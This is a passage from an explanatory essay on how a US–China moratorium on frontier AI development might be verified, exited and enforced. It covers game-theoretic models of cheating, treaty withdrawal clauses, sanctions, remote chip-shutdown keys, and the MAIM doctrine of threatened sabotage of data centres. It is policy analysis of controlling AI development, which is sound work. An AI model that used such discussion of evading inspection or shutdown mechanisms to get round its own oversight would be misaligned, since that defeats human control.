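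Waiting until 2035 to pause would leave six years after the agreement to develop the verification methods that Scher and Thiergart found unready. Until then, the open projects would also give both governments some protection against a secret project that inspectors missed.

That protection would end in 2035. By then, existing models could do much of the research needed to build better ones, which is why Scher and colleagues want to stop earlier. Once such models exist, inspectors have to check both whether a data centre is training a new model and how it is using existing ones. The second check is more intrusive and may be much harder.

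Plan A's five-year pause is also much longer than the 18.9 months that Gan's baseline agreement can hold. In a variant with slower AI progress and a six-year pause, cooperation still ends after about 19 months, or about 28 with matched safety research. Gan's pause begins at a lower level of AI than Plan A's, so these numbers don't apply directly to Plan A. But they suggest that Plan A would need a limit on chips, much cheaper monitoring, or both.

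### How an agreement would end

Governments will ask how they can withdraw before they sign. Finke examined nine treaties on weapons and the environment and found that none states what would count as success and end the treaty. They mostly set time limits and rules for withdrawal.

Scher and colleagues would end the moratorium only when certain conditions were met, including years of success in alignment research, agreement among experts that the methods work, and controls on misuse. Countries would meet every three years to review the treaty. Tying the end of the moratorium to safety makes sense, but people would argue for a long time about whether the conditions had been met, and a country that expected to gain from a restart would have a motive to say they had.

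A fixed date like Plan A's 2040 avoids that argument but does not depend on whether AI has become safe to develop. Finke warns that developers confident of a restart would use the last years to prepare for it. But Gan's model shows that a fixed date leaves less reason to attempt a secret advance near the end, because the advance would no longer have time to succeed before everyone restarts.

Finke recommends, as a compromise, an agreement that would run for five years while a new organisation worked out the conditions for relaxing it. If governments rejected those conditions, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it. A country could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. Finke chose four months because that is the shortest time in which anyone has built a frontier data centre, so the signatories could respond if a country outside the agreement began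 to catch up. If no such country existed, Finke would omit the withdrawal clause.

Four months' notice would be enough for a rival that could restart AI development in one or two. But notice helps only if the departing country has not already prepared. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, after years of nuclear work, and tested a bomb in 2006. The United States and China still disagree with North Korea more about its bomb than about the rules of withdrawal. Whether a country had left an AI moratorium legally would likewise matter little once it had superintelligence.

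### Resuming development

If inspectors found a violation, the simplest response would be to end the pause. The wronged country could do this without the other's permission, and it could restart quickly if its engineers and chips were ready, as American nuclear testers were in 1961. But the same readiness would also make it easier to cheat.

A threat to resume development deters cheating only if the potential cheater believes it. Under Gan's third proposition, the threat is credible when the control a country would regain by restarting is worth more than the added cost and danger of a race. In the baseline case, the control is worth 1.2 and the cost and danger total 0.8, so the country restarts.

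The threat of a race cannot deter cheating if the race itself is too dangerous. In Gan's full simulation, which uses harsher numbers than the game, a race from the start of the pause carries an 80% chance of catastrophe. The leader would then rather let the follower cheat than race it, and since the follower knows this, no amount of monitoring can deter it. The threat becomes believable only after 6.1 months of safety research, when a race is survivable enough. Cooperation can then hold until month 10.4. People who favour a halt because they think racing is close to suicidal therefore cannot rely on the threat of a race to enforce the halt.

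Resuming development is also a better response to a violation for the country that is ahead. Gan assumes that each country would win half of the control in an open race. If China expected less than a third, then on Gan's other numbers it would do better to stay paused after an American breakout than to join a race it would probably lose. The pessimism of Chinese researchers at the AGI-Next summit suggests that it might well expect less. Beijing might race anyway, out of pride or fear, but it would want some other protection before it signed.

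### Sanctions and remote shutdown

Sanctions are less dangerous than a race but usually slow. The United Nations first imposed them on Iran's nuclear programme in 2006, and Iran agreed to limits in 2015 in exchange for having most of them lifted. The response windows in Gan's examples are at most 18 months. The United States and China could each veto sanctions in the Security Council, so in practice either country would have to impose its own on the other.

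Some economic measures would work faster because they would affect AI directly. If the United States had relaxed its chip controls as part of the agreement, it could restore them within days. Gan finds that cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter lengthens a 12-month catch-up time to 13.5 months. This would help, but only a little, because the follower would keep the chips it had already bought. China could stop exporting rare earths and data centre components, although American companies would have stocks to draw on.

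Sanctions are probably most useful for deterring governments from cheating. Finke assumes that, without a way to shut down each other's AI, the great powers would face only minor material penalties and would comply mainly to protect their reputations. But reputation matters much less to a country that expects superintelligence to end its need to trade and negotiate with others.

Remote shutdown would be a stronger measure. Finke describes proposals under which the signatories hold keys to one another's AI infrastructure, and any of them can halt development by withholding its key. Scher and colleagues also list remote deactivation among the methods inspectors might use, but they leave the decision to the council, where the cheater has a veto. They estimate that chips secure enough for remote control are two to five years away. Such a system would work well if a government seized its declared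 data centres, but it could not shut down chips that the government had never declared. Each military would also worry that its rival might use the keys in a crisis unrelated to AI.

### Threatened sabotage

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang of Scale AI proposed a harsher kind of deterrence in *Superintelligence Strategy*, which they called mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, a state that tries to dominate the world through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt. The rivals might begin by spying and secretly corrupting training runs, then launch cyberattacks on power supplies and cooling systems, and finally bomb the data centres.

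Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the great powers are already in roughly this position, with or without a treaty. To make it more stable, they propose that governments explain in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and find ways to distinguish threatening projects from ordinary uses of AI.

Sabotage would let China answer a violation in a way that resuming development would not, because a country does not have to be ahead in AI to cut the power to a data centre. It could also make an agreement last longer. In Gan's game, a cheater whom inspectors catch in time still gets a payoff of 1.0 from the race that follows. If sabotage reduced that payoff to zero, a 22% chance of discovery would be enough to deter cheating. The critical window would shrink to about 4.4 months, and cooperation could hold until roughly month 30.

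Critics worry most about war. Scher and colleagues cite the American bombing of Iraq in 1998, the Stuxnet computer worm that wrecked Iranian centrifuges, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in June 2025 as precedents for attacking a forbidden programme. None of these was an attack on a country with nuclear weapons. Supporters can reply that sabotage need not involve bombs, and that a state which expected its rival to gain total dominance would be tempted to attack even without an agreement, so it is safer to settle the rules beforehand. The reply is fair, but a government that had promised not to regard an air strike as aggression might well break that promise when attacked.

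Sabotage also depends on knowing what to attack. Under mutual assured destruction, a country can retaliate after a nuclear attack, but under MAIM it has to find the project and stop it first, so the limits on detection apply in full. A hidden site with 1,000 chips is as hard for saboteurs to find as it is for inspectors. Threats can still deter a government that is unsure how well it has hidden its site, especially if the project needs thousands of staff, but they would do little against a small team with a much better algorithm.

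Without a treaty, nobody knows what should trigger an attack. Any large training run might be a bid for dominance or just an attempt to improve a chatbot slightly. A state that attacked on suspicion would be attacking constantly, but by the time it had proof, it might be too late. A moratorium would help because a training run above an agreed limit is a much clearer signal than a rival's presumed intentions. MAIM was meant as a substitute for a moratorium, but it may therefore work better as a way to enforce one.

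A clear limit would not prevent mistakes. In the earlier example of the badly designed Chinese data centre, American analysts put the chance of cheating at 43%, although there was none. If Washington responded with a secret programme of its own, it could stop when it learned the truth, but it could not undo an air strike. The draft by Scher and colleagues tries to reduce this danger by making force a last resort and requiring the attacker to state publicly what it is attacking and when it will stop. But it waives the earlier steps in an emergency, when governments are most likely to be wrong.

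Even a successful attack may delay the cheater by only a few months. Iran replaced the centrifuges that Stuxnet destroyed, and an AI developer could keep copies of its models and algorithms elsewhere. The delay might give the other country time to restart its own programme, or give diplomats time to negotiate, but it would be less useful if the cheater tried again at a better-hidden site.

Finally, each country would have to leave its data centres open to attack. A government that feared sabotage would want to bury them, scatter them or surround them with air defences, which would also make them harder to inspect. Scher and colleagues want chips concentrated in declared places partly because they would be easier to disable there. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted a similar vulnerability in 1972, when the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited their defences against each other's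 missiles. It lasted thirty years, until the United States withdrew to build defences that the treaty had prohibited.
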